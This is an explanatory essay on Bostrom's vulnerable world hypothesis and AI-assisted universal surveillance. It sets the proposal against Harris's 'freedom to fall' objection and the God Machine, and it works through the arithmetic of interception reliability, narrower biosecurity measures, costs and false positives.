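# Preventive global surveillance against catastrophic acts and the freedom to do wrong

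## What is the proposal, and what is the objection to it?

Preventive global surveillance is the idea that governments might one day have to watch everyone on Earth, all the time, so that police can stop anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. The best-known version comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes a world in which everyone wears a camera and a microphone, and artificial intelligence monitors the feeds. One standing objection to machines that prevent wrongdoing is older than Bostrom's paper. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), the bioethicist John Harris argued that people who cannot do wrong cannot be good either. He was writing about drugs and genetic treatments for making people more moral, not surveillance.

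### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is an idea or invention. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy. He adds that people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

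To show what a black ball could look like, Bostrom rewrites the history of the atomic bomb. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in the newspaper that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the extraction of energy from the atom as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb based on this reaction turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. In Bostrom's alternative scenario, which he calls "easy nukes", a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass would have been enough.

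In that world Szilard has no good option. He cannot tell his colleagues why they must stop publishing without spreading the secret, and without an explanation they have little reason to listen. A government ban on nuclear physics would leave idle physicists guessing at the reason, and some would guess right. The police could confiscate glass and batteries, but shards of glass would lie about the landscape for years. Nihilists, extortionists, and people who wanted to "see what would happen" would destroy many cities. In Bostrom's optimistic ending, the survivors abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity, watched by informers and subject to police raids. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build another bomb.

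### The hypothesis and its parts

The vulnerable world hypothesis, the general claim behind the story, is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Bostrom adds that the hypothesis could be true without civilization being doomed.

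Bostrom calls the present world order the semi-anarchic default condition and gives it three features. First, states have limited means of preventive policing, so they cannot watch people and intervene reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do what more than 99% of people strongly reject. Second, global governance is weak, and no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate where their vital security is at stake. Third, there are many actors, with the usual human range of motives. Most care a good deal about money, status or comfort, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilization even if they themselves would lose a great deal.

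Bostrom finds it plausible that the residual includes more than one person in a million, or more than eight thousand people in a world of eight billion, and that no threat would deter them. He does not derive the figure from data but argues that human character varies so much that some fraction of people will choose any action, however immoral or self-defeating. There is firmer evidence that the number is above zero. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist network al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them. These examples do not settle whether either group would have wanted to bring down civilization as a whole.

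Bostrom defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than 50% in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15% or less. Bostrom set the threshold below human extinction because he wanted a level of harm bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic surveillance or world government, and he thinks harm well short of extinction would be enough. The threshold is still so high that he counts even the attacks of 11 September 2001 as "insignificantly small-scale".

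Easy nukes is an example of a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The harder a technology is to use, the more destructive it must be to qualify. If five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, the case may not qualify, because most cities would probably survive. It would qualify if they could use that year to make a germ that kills billions from a single release. The attackers don't need to coordinate, since a few hundred people who have never met could cause enough devastation by each destroying one city.

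Bostrom also describes other vulnerabilities. A new weapon might give an advantage to whichever state strikes first, millions of people might each do slight damage that adds up, or an experiment might go wrong in a way nobody foresaw. Watching individuals helps much less against these, so the case for universal surveillance rests mainly on Type-1 vulnerabilities.

### What Bostrom claims for the panopticon

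Bostrom writes that protecting against a Type-1 vulnerability would require states to monitor their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction. He illustrates this with a "high-tech panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a prison where one guard could watch every cell. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones, and AI classifies the wearer's activity in real time. When something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a human officer, who can question the wearer through the tag or send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom explains in a note that he chose the tag's Orwellian name on purpose, as a reminder of the other uses such a system could have.

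Bostrom told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", and he conceded that both surveillance and global governance have "huge downsides". The proposal is still easy to read as a recommendation, and some people read it that way. The same Cherwell article, *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, reports on a talk he gave in April 2019 and describes him as arguing "in favour of mass surveillance".

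The text of the paper supports what he says. Bostrom concludes that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and preventive policing, meaning a reason that counts in favour but that other reasons may outweigh. He adds that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He treats its truth as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He "offers no judgment" on whether the world should build such a system, all things considered.

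He also says that he will write "almost nothing" about the potential downsides, partly because people already know them well, and he warns readers not to take his silence as a sign that the objections are weak. Late in the paper, he does list a few. Despots could use surveillance to protect themselves from revolt, an intolerant majority could impose its views, and people who feel they are always being recorded might become guarded and bland. These are political and social harms. The list does not include a different sort of worry, which is whether a person who cannot complete a terrible act is still a free moral agent.

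### Where "freedom to fall" comes from

That worry comes from a separate debate about whether to change people. In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu published a paper motivated by much the same fear as Bostrom's. Harris quotes their argument in five steps. Great harm is easier to cause than equally great benefit. Scientific progress increasingly lets small groups, or even individuals, harm millions, for example with nuclear or biological weapons. Even if only a tiny fraction of humanity is immoral enough to want this, a population as large as Earth's is bound to include some such people. Moral enhancement extensive enough to rule them out does not exist and is not likely to exist soon. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement (drugs or other methods that raise mental powers) would add to the danger by speeding up science.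 Persson and Savulescu concluded that safe and effective moral enhancement, if ever developed, should be compulsory.

Their third claim is close to what Bostrom, eleven years later, called the apocalyptic residual, but his remedy differs from theirs. He doubts that anything short of re-engineering human nature worldwide would shrink the residual enough, since for some black balls one remaining person would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

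Harris objected to the 2008 paper on several grounds. He denied that harming is generally quicker than helping, and pointed to Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in December 2009 overpowered a man trying to set off a bomb on a flight to Detroit with 290 people aboard. He argued that incompetence may be as likely a source of disaster as malice, and that moral enhancement does nothing to reduce incompetence. He thought that if cognitive enhancement were held back, people would die every day because discoveries came late or never. He preferred to make people better by the old methods of upbringing and education.

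The part of his reply with the most lasting influence, though, is about liberty. It starts from a line in Book III of Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says he made mankind "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris takes this to mean that even God could not have made human beings unable to fall and also left them free. Freedom, he argues, lies in the gap between knowing the good and doing it. If people could not fall, good conduct would not be a choice, and Harris writes that "There is no virtue in doing what you must."

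Harris applies this even to large disasters. He writes that he would not wish to sacrifice freedom for survival, though he admits he might lack the courage when the time came. A rejoinder, *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, criticizes him for giving more space to Milton and Golding than to stating the worry philosophically. The criticism is partly fair, since "freedom to fall" can mean several things, and *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* finds Harris inconsistent about why the freedom matters.

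### The God Machine

In 2012 Savulescu and Persson answered Harris with a thought experiment about a God Machine. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu 2016) describes it as a "super-duper computer". It monitors the mental states of every human being and can alter them within nanoseconds, without the person noticing. It intervenes only against grossly immoral acts such as murder, torture and rape. When someone is about to decide on such an act, or has just decided, the machine makes them change their mind or forget about it. It does not prevent petty theft or tax evasion, because Savulescu and Persson regard interference with freedom as bad in itself and think only the prevention of something worse can justify it. They do not expect anyone to build the machine in the foreseeable future, if ever. They use it to ask whether there is any rational basis for the horror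 most people feel at the idea.

The panopticon differs from the God Machine in that it stops people's actions without changing their motives. If a man set out to release a plague, the God Machine would make him drop the idea or forget it, and he would never learn why. Under the panopticon, his motives would remain his own. He could go on wanting to release the plague, decide to do it and gather his equipment, but then a voice from the tag would ask him what he was doing, and the police would take him away.

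Blocking a deed in this way does not make anyone better. In *Better Living Through Chemistry*, Robert Sparrow (2013) gives the example of sedative gas, which can stop an assault halfway through, though hardly anyone would call that moral enhancement. Even the God Machine's inventors class it only as moral intervention, not moral enhancement, as Garry Young (2020) notes in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*.

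### Interception, deterrence and punishment

Both machines work by interception, which means stopping an act before it is complete. People already do this. Schuringa, for example, stopped a bombing with his bare hands, and Harris tells the story with admiration. The new element is a system that would intercept anyone, anywhere, with near certainty.

Criminal law works mostly through deterrence and punishment, which leave people able to break the law and take the consequences. Deterrence gives a would-be offender a reason to hold back, usually the prospect of getting caught, and punishment comes after the deed. Persson and Savulescu accept that their God Machine goes further, since it removes the ability to do grave wrong. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes their 2012 line on serious crime: "What we weren't free to do, the God Machine makes strictly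 impossible." The panopticon falls somewhere between criminal law and the God Machine, because it lets people form a plan and begin on it but, if it works, stops them from finishing.

Harris makes a similar distinction. He is troubled by measures that make immoral acts impossible, as opposed to simply making such acts wrong and giving people moral, legal and prudential reasons to refrain. He can accept ordinary legal threats, but these fail against the people who worry Bostrom, the "apocalyptic residual", because they ignore such reasons. Bostrom argues that for a sufficiently destructive technology, deterrence would fall short even if every perpetrator were certain to be caught, and punishment is no use once cities have been destroyed.

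One possible response is to let the system intercept only attempts at civilizational catastrophe. Bostrom does not propose this limit. The capacity he describes would suppress whatever a very large supermajority strongly disapproves of, and he counts the near-elimination of many ordinary crimes among its likely benefits. The God Machine does have a limit, but it would still prevent every murder. Under a catastrophe-only limit, people could still lie, steal and even kill, and would lose only the power to bring down civilization. Would that leave enough freedom to fall to meet Harris's objection? And how much liberty would people lose under a system that has to watch billions who will never plan such an act?

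## Why might preventing catastrophe require watching everyone?

Neither question would be pressing if a less drastic measure could work, but Bostrom doubts that one could. He lists the ways a civilization might protect itself against a black ball, argues that the milder ones each leave some Type-1 vulnerabilities open, and concludes that only very effective preventive policing covers the rest. He wants general protection against any easily made weapon, including those nobody has thought of. A measure that stopped nearly every attack with germs would therefore fall short, because it would do nothing about a bomb made of glass and a battery.

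### Ruling out milder remedies

The simplest way to avoid a black ball would be to stop developing technology. Bostrom counts ideas, institutions and ways of organizing people as technology, along with machines, so this would mean ending almost all inventive activity everywhere. He considers that unrealistic, and he thinks that success would itself be an existential catastrophe because humanity would stagnate permanently. He does favour giving up particular lines of research, such as laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could lower the barriers to making weapons material. The method might make nuclear power slightly cheaper, but that would not justify the risk.

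This selective restraint is half of what he calls differential technological development, which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. It can help even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, because the order still matters. For example, it is better to have the vaccine before the germ. Even a month's delay could help if every month without a defence carries a serious risk. But the approach depends on predicting whether a technology will be dangerous before anyone invents it. It also fails where attack is easier than defence and stays that way however far technology advances.

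Another option is to change what people want, but this does little good where one remaining attacker would be enough to cause a catastrophe. For other weapons the number of attackers matters, but Bostrom finds it more plausible that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by 5% or 10% than by half.

His reason is that nobody knows how many attackers a new weapon would need to devastate civilization. It might be one or thousands. He suggests treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely, so the number is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. (Statisticians call this a uniform prior in log space.) Cutting a residual of 8,000 people to 4,000 would then save civilization only if the weapon needs more than 4,000 attackers and no more than 8,000. That range covers 0.3 orders of magnitude, while the range from 1 to 8,000 covers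 3.9, so the cut reduces the risk by about 8% (0.3 divided by 3.9). On the same assumptions, a campaign that dissuaded 99% of would-be attackers, leaving only 80, would remove about half the risk.

That result depends on the prior. Halving the number of users would help far more if we had reason to expect weapons that need thousands of users to do enough damage. Bostrom also makes an exception for the first few years of a new technology, when perhaps only specialists in certain laboratories can use it. Screening those specialists carefully could gain time.

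Secrecy might buy time too, but Bostrom calls censorship a stopgap at best, because other people can rediscover what one scientist hides. Leaks are also likely once many people know. If a hundred people share a secret and each has an independent 3% chance of publishing it, the chance that it stays secret is about 5%. The historical record is also discouraging. Szilard persuaded some physicists not to publish on fission, but others wanted their work in the journals or thought openness sacred. A debate among scientists about withholding avian flu research drew more attention to the results than quiet publication would have. Bostrom concedes that this record may mislead, since a successfully suppressed discovery would not appear in it.

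Controlling materials works well against threats that require plutonium or enriched uranium, but governments could not guard a material as common as window glass. Deterrence fails against people who do not mind getting caught, and one laboratory's caution does little if a dozen others continue the same work.

That leaves surveillance, which has to cover nearly everyone. Bostrom mentions a partial version in which only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" would wear the tags. This would be enough if the authorities could put every future attacker on the list. But if anybody can make the weapon from household goods, the attacker may be someone nobody had reason to suspect.

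Surveillance also has to cover every country. If one release of a germ could kill billions, a single state without adequate controls would endanger all the others. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. He applies the comparison even to an otherwise well-governed state that refuses surveillance only because its constitution protects privacy.

Finally, the system may have to be built before anyone knows which threat it will be needed for. Bostrom imagines that a leading laboratory publishes a paper and, the following week, a blogger posts a clever way to turn the result into a weapon. The warning time could be hours or days, whereas a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build. He suggests that states could build it in advance and leave most of its powers unused, though he admits that this would make oppression more likely. This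 step requires more of the public than any other in the argument, because people would have to accept the system while the threat was only a possibility.

### How reliable would interception have to be?

Bostrom's figure of one in a million would put the residual at 8,000 people. If each of them tried to destroy a city and police stopped 99% of the attempts, 80 cities would still be destroyed. To bring the expected number of failures below one, police would need a success rate above 7,999 in 8,000, which is just under 99.99%.

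The demand is at least as severe when a single successful attempt could end civilization. If there are 100 such attempts and the police stop each with probability *p*, the chance of surviving them all is *p*¹⁰⁰. For a 99% chance of survival, *p* must be about 99.99%.

| Share of attempts stopped | Cities lost if 8,000 people each attack one | Chance of surviving 100 attempts, any of which could end civilization |
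|---|---|---|
| 90% | 800 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 80 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 8 | 90% |
| 99.99% | about 1 | 99% |

The column about cities sets a stricter goal than Bostrom needs. His threshold for devastation is about 1.2 billion deaths. If each attack killed a million people, it would take 1,200 successful attacks to reach that number, and police could stay below it by stopping 85% of the 8,000. If each attack killed ten million, they would have to stop 98.5%. The economy would presumably collapse well before the 1,200th city was lost, so even in the first case police would have to stop more than 85%. Still, a system built to prevent devastation could be considerably looser than one built to never lose a city.

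The germ scenario allows no such slack. The risk may be even higher than the table suggests, because the calculation covers only 100 attempts and treats them as independent. An attacker who found a blind spot might publish it, which would improve later attackers' odds. And if 100 people tried every year, a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe each year would mean only a 37% chance of avoiding it for a century.

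These numbers depend on the size of the residual. If it were one person in a billion, there would be eight attackers, and stopping 87.5% of them would reduce expected failures to one.

### How many people would do it?

The figure of one in a million covers people with different aims. Few of the extortionists and curious people in the easy-nukes story would want to end civilization. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, a book chapter on people willing to destroy the world, distinguishes four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, setting off an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. A weapon that destroys one city at a time is dangerous even if the people who have it share none of these aims. But anyone who knowingly used a weapon that kills billions at once would have to want something close to the worst of these outcomes, and there must be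 far fewer such people.

Most terrorists would not want to destroy the world. The essay *Who shapes global risk?* gives the example of rebels fighting an authoritarian regime at home, who have no reason to use a weapon that would kill the people they hope to free. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) describes more unusual groups that might, including apocalyptic terrorists, who believe the world must be destroyed to be saved, and future ecoterrorists. It also includes some negative utilitarians, who hold that morality is about minimizing suffering and might infer that a world without people would be best.

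Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, examined both the motives and the means. They accept a version of the argument from large numbers: they think it almost certain that, among eight billion people, at least a handful will conclude that exterminating humanity is the answer to their problems. A handful is enough to establish that the residual exists, but falls far short of establishing that it includes 8,000 people.

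They also found groups with such aims. A radical environmental group called RISE planned to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small enlightened group. In its manifesto, the Gaia Liberation Front called humanity a virus and a cancer. The best-documented case is Aum Shinrikyo, whose leader, Asahara Shoko, came to believe that the cult had to bring about the apocalypse itself. Aum turned to violence after it failed to win seats in the Japanese parliament, and the weapons it sought included a device for causing earthquakes. On 20 March 1995, its members released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands.

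Aum therefore supports Bostrom's argument about motive but is evidence against his argument about means, at least for the 1990s. Kallenborn and Ackerman make the same point about such groups in general, whose ambitions have vastly exceeded their capabilities. They are also somewhat reassured that attacks on this scale have been much harder for one person than for a group. Unlike a lone misanthrope, a group needs a motive that its members can share, and few ideologies call for the end of the world. They concluded that terrorists were extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term.

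Two things limit that conclusion. By existential harm they meant extinction or a global collapse of civilization, a higher threshold than the death of 15% of humanity. They also wrote in 2023, when they could already see biotechnology getting easier to use. They pointed to an annual competition in which student teams, some still at school, engineer organisms at a level that only experienced staff in advanced laboratories could have managed several years before. Experts disagreed about how quickly the remaining obstacles would be overcome.

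AI has since become far more capable, which bears directly on their reassuring point about groups. Someone who can get expert help from a machine has less need to recruit an expert, and so less need for an ideology that would attract one. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect the open release of highly capable models to drastically increase the danger from malicious actors, for instance by helping them develop biological weapons. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development. Their claim is a forecast, and advice from a model does not supply materials or practical skill, which matter a great deal in a laboratory.

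Computer attacks need no laboratory, and AI agents can now carry them out as well as plan them. Most such attacks fall far short of catastrophe on Bostrom's scale. But Kallenborn and Ackerman worry about intrusions into the systems that control nuclear weapons or warn of a nuclear attack, which might let a small group start a war with a state's weapons. They report that many experts consider American systems relatively secure, perhaps because the technology is so old, but are less sure about some other countries' systems. Governments could address this threat by protecting a small number of systems extremely well instead of watching every possible hacker.

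### Could people map the dangerous inventions in advance?

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to starting from the urn picture, which makes invention look like luck. If the danger comes from drawing balls blindly, he argues, the sensible response is to look inside the urn. He wants researchers to map possible technologies and how each depends on others, as "tech trees" do in strategy games. Governments could then avoid the dangerous branches and would have less need to police everybody.

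Ćirković compares the task to repairing a car. An owner who knows nothing about engines cannot tell which of tens of thousands of parts has failed. A mechanic does not know every part either, but has a good working knowledge of what the main groups of parts do and which tend to wear out. Ćirković thinks technology can be understood in a similar way because it develops in steps, with testing and adjustment at each one. Engineers already study devices that nobody can build yet but that known physics allows. Forecasters combine expert surveys, patent analysis and simulations to rank technologies in particular industries, such as aerospace.

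The obvious objection to mapping possible technologies is that there are too many of them, and that the ones nobody predicted have few visible links to present knowledge. Ćirković answers with failed predictions, such as Auguste Comte's claim that people would never learn what distant stars are made of and Orville Wright's that no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris. He admits that these examples do not show that such a map is possible, but says the burden of proof lies on those who call it impossible. The examples could equally support the objection, since they show how badly well-informed people judge what technology will do, and a black ball would be another such surprise.

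Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) points to a deeper difficulty, though it was not a reply to the proposal: even experts can fail to foresee a dangerous technology. Nielsen recounts that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, predicted as "an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy was not a fool, since before anyone understood nuclear physics, it was absurd to think that bringing two lumps of metal together could destroy a city.

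To show how such a danger might go unnoticed, Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and deserts of magnesium sand, each grain covered by a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames, so the inhabitants have never seen a fire and would find the idea far-fetched. Yet a hot enough ignition source could set the sand alight, and the fire would spread across the deserts because burning magnesium can draw oxygen out of carbon dioxide. Nielsen checked the chemistry only roughly. In his example, the inhabitants are protected mainly by their ignorance of the danger, and the research needed to identify it would remove that protection.

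A map of dangerous technologies would itself be dangerous because, as Bostrom notes, risk assessment can increase risk by producing information that helps attackers. Perhaps a small, closely guarded group could keep the map, but that would bring back the problem of secrecy. A coarse map would be safer. It might mark whole fields as needing care without working out which dangerous technologies they could lead to, much as Bostrom does when he advises people to think twice before improving machines that make DNA. This would help direct money and attention, though it would not find every black ball.

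Ćirković also questions the assumption that the size of the residual is fixed. People join it because of what happens to them, and he proposes working to deradicalize them, partly because he thinks oppression produces attackers. He accepts that some would remain. If the logarithmic reasoning is right, deradicalization would help only modestly unless it were astonishingly successful, but he hopes it would at least buy time.

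### Would faster progress be safer?

Nielsen calls the opposing view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its own end nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay about as weak as they are today. He believed this for most of his life without examining it, and he suspects that many technology enthusiasts still do. The two hypotheses are the ends of a range, and he does not think anyone can test either in the usual way, because they concern all possible future technologies. He moved towards the vulnerable end because scientists over the past century repeatedly found powerful effects that nobody had suspected.

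He also points out that a technology is dangerous only in certain surroundings. Fire threatens a city much less if it has fire engines, building codes and materials that do not burn, and whether a germ causes a pandemic depends on the immunity people already have. So in the urn metaphor, the colour of a ball can depend on which balls were drawn before it.

People who defend what they call Enlightenment values, meaning political liberty and technological progress, argue that if nearly every dangerous invention has an antidote, the best policy is to invent quickly and develop many technologies at once. In an urn of 100 balls, where one black ball is a dangerous invention and another ball is its antidote, people who draw one at a time have a 50% chance of finding the antidote first. If they draw ten at a time, there is a 9% chance that both come out together, which raises the overall chance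 of safety to about 55%. Drawing faster also shortens the time the world has the danger without the antidote. If the black ball would arrive in 10 years and its antidote in 30, doubling the pace brings them forward to years 5 and 15 and cuts that time from 20 years to 10.

The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but the gain from larger handfuls is small, and the model leaves out the time it takes to use an antidote. A vaccine protects people only after factories have made it and nurses have given it to them, while an attacker needs only one working weapon. Cutting the exposure from twenty years to ten helps little if somebody attacks in the first month. The argument also depends mostly on the assumption that every black ball has an antidote. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability closes when protection becomes good and cheap enough, but he worries about cases in which it never does, and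 nuclear weapons may be one of them.

So the argument gives a much stronger reason to speed up protective technology than to speed up all technology, because faster progress overall also brings the black ball sooner and leaves governments less time to prepare.

### What narrower measures can do

Bostrom himself says that anyone trying to protect civilization might sensibly begin with partial solutions, and most of those he suggests concern biology. Laboratories that need made-to-order DNA could buy it from a few closely monitored companies instead of owning the machines that make it. The companies could then check each order and the customer's identity. Governments could track key equipment, require background checks for staff in certain laboratories, protect whistleblowers, and support a stronger Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons.

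Some of this was in place when he wrote in 2019. The United States tightened access to dangerous pathogens after the anthrax letters of 2001, and its federal agencies vet the people who handle them. He thought these controls were weak because countries did not coordinate, so a bad actor could look for a country with lax rules, and because they concentrated on samples of microbes when knowledge and technique were becoming the greater worry. Capable AI makes the second weakness worse, since people can get knowledge from a model without handling a sample.

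All these measures involve watching only people who work in certain laboratories or buy certain products. Other measures, such as better detection of outbreaks, stronger public health services and cleaner indoor air, would reduce the harm from a germ, whoever released it, without requiring anyone to be watched. They would also help against natural epidemics, so the money would not be wasted if no attack ever came.

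No single barrier of this kind would stop 99.99% of attacks, but several combined could come close. If three independent barriers each stopped 95%, only one attempt in 8,000 would get past all three, which is the reliability needed against 8,000 attackers. Real barriers are not fully independent, because an attacker skilled enough to fool a DNA company may also know how to get around the next check. Even so, the arithmetic that makes universal surveillance look necessary doesn't require any single system to provide all the reliability.

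Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has turned the preference for defence into a programme called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which calls for heavy investment in technologies that protect people. Nielsen thinks it overlaps a good deal with Bostrom's differential development, and that neither man has explained how to make protective work profitable. Safety is largely a public good, so markets supply too little of it. Nielsen's suggestions include new financial instruments for funding public goods and a tax on dangerous AI modelled on carbon taxes.

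Barnett and Scher doubt that the programme would be enough even if it were funded. They argue that some new technologies look much easier to turn into weapons than to defend against, and give biological weapons as their example. If they are right, air filters and vaccines will always lag behind new weapons. This is a serious objection to relying on defence alone, but a weaker one to combining defence with controls on who can obtain the means of attack.

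Barnett and Scher would control AI instead. Training the most advanced models takes many thousands of specialized chips, and they want governments to develop the ability to monitor those chips and, if necessary, halt the training. Such chips, like uranium, are easier to control than a common material such as window glass. If AI is what would make it easy for amateurs to build a weapon, governments could monitor data centres rather than the amateurs. Barnett and Scher warn that the number of chips required could change. A halt also wouldn't affect models that people have already copied.

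These measures protect against particular dangers, and perhaps only for a while, as Bostrom would rightly reply. They would not stop a weapon that used everyday materials, worked at once and allowed no defence, but nobody knows of such a weapon. For the biological and computer attacks that people can already foresee, there are laboratories, suppliers, chips and control systems to guard, so the claim that only universal surveillance would work is much weaker.

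The strength of Bostrom's case for surveillance depends on how probable the vulnerable world hypothesis is. His case for the panopticon in particular depends on the probability of a black ball that universal surveillance would catch and narrower measures would miss. If the hypothesis had a 10% chance of being true, and narrower measures could handle four out of five of the possible black balls, that probability would be at most 2%. A 2% chance of harm on this scale would still be alarming, but it would support watching everyone only if the system could pick out the few people it was meant to find.

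## Could the system find a plotter among eight billion people?

Bostrom describes the high-tech panopticon in a single vignette and adds in a note that the details are only for illustration. He says its success would depend on how long an attacker needs to prepare, how much of the preparation is observable, and whether it looks different from things people should be free to do. Mistakes can occur at every stage, so it helps to follow one suspicious act from the camera to the arrest.

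### From the tag to the arrest

People wear a freedom tag around their necks that continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI algorithms use hand movements, nearby objects and other cues in the surroundings to classify what the wearer is doing. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough other sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles.

If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to one of several "patriot monitoring stations", vast office complexes that operate day and night. A "freedom officer" watches the video on several screens, listens through headphones and decides what to do. The officer may ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or may send someone to investigate. The wearer is arrested only if they refuse to stop after repeated warnings. This sequence could work against someone who needs three weeks to build a device,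 but it would be too slow to stop someone about to open a vial.

In one variant, the software anonymizes a suspicious feed and sends it to 100 randomly chosen citizens, who have a duty to watch it and vote. If at least ten think it deserves investigation, the authorities receive the version that identifies the wearer. The low threshold makes sense because missing a plotter is much worse than making a needless inquiry, but the result depends heavily on how suspicious ordinary viewers are. If viewers judge independently and each has a 5% chance of finding an innocent clip suspicious, ten or more will do so about 3% of the time. If each has a 10% chance, that rises to 55%. A plotter's clip that one viewer in five finds suspicious would almost always pass the threshold. The vote would therefore work well unless many innocent people looked slightly odd. After a frightening news story about a new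 weapon, viewers would probably become suspicious of the same things at the same time.

### What it would cost

Bostrom writes that if the price fell to around $140 per person per year, the system could monitor the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. When he published the paper in 2019, there were about 7.7 billion people, so the system would have cost about $1.08 trillion a year. According to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), world output that year was $88.5 trillion at market exchange rates and $140.6 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for a dollar buying more in poorer countries. The system would have cost 1.2% of world output by the first measure and 0.8% by the second, so the claim was true only at purchasing power parity.

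Growth and inflation have since made the claim true on both measures. The IMF projects world output for 2026 at $126.3 trillion at market rates and $222.8 trillion at purchasing power parity. Monitoring eight billion people at $140 each would cost 0.9% of the first figure or 0.5% of the second. Neither measure fits the system perfectly, because a poor country would pay world prices for imported cameras and chips but local wages to its officers.

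The $140 figure adds more uncertainty than the choice of measure. Bostrom suggests that the cost might fall to this level as cameras, data transmission, storage and computing get cheaper, but he does not itemize it. It comes to 38 cents a day, or 1.6 cents for each hour of video, which has to cover the tag, the network, the AI analysis and everyone who works in the monitoring stations.

He adds that at this price the system would plausibly save money, because less crime would mean less spending on police, courts and prisons. Under a catastrophe-only limit most of that saving would disappear, since the system would have to leave thieves and ordinary murderers to the existing police. The world would then be paying about a trillion dollars a year for protection against catastrophe alone, which could still be worth the money if the danger were real and the system worked.

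### The arithmetic of rare plotters

Bostrom's figure of one plotter per million people implies 8,000 plotters among the world's eight billion people. Suppose the system flags 99% of them, or 7,920, and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent people, or about 8 million. Only about one flagged person in a thousand would then be a plotter.

The system gives the right answer for 99% of the guilty and 99.9% of the innocent, but there are a million innocent people for every plotter. An error rate of 0.1% among the innocent therefore flags far more people than there are plotters in the world. Statisticians call the share of plotters in the population the base rate, and when it is this low, most alarms will be false unless the test is almost perfect.

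With a false positive rate of 0.01%, the system would flag 800,000 innocent people, or about 100 for every plotter if there were 8,000 plotters. Bostrom uses the same ratio when he predicts that, after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably strongly support a policy that imprisoned a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. Here, that would mean imprisoning about 800,000 innocent people. His prediction concerns what frightened people would accept, not what would be just. In a note, he describes a milder policy that would bar weak suspects from getting the equipment and materials for the weapon. An innocent person could live with that much more easily, at least if the weapon required materials less common than glass and batteries.

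The ratio also depends on how many plotters there are, and there is little evidence for the figure of 8,000. Kallenborn and Ackerman were confident only of a handful. The table compares 8,000 plotters with eight, again assuming the system flags 99% of them.

| False positive rate | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter, if there are 8,000 plotters | Innocent people per plotter, if there are 8 |
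|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | about 10,000 | about 10 million |
| 0.1% | 8 million | about 1,000 | about 1 million |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | about 100 | about 100,000 |
| 0.001% | 80,000 | about 10 | about 10,000 |

If there were only eight plotters, the system would have to wrongly flag no more than about one person in ten million to reach the ratio of 100 to one. The fewer plotters there are, the larger the share of alarms that are false, even though a single plotter with the right germ might cause a catastrophe.

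These figures are for a single screening, but the panopticon would screen people every day. If the false positive rate were 0.1% a day and errors on different days were independent, the system would flag 31% of innocent people at least once a year, or about 2.4 billion. At 0.01% a day, it would flag nearly 290 million. Daily screening also gives the system more chances to detect a plotter, but only on days when he is preparing something, while innocent people can be wrongly flagged on any day. To flag no more than 800,000 innocent people in a year, the system could make only about one mistake per 3.65 million daily checks.

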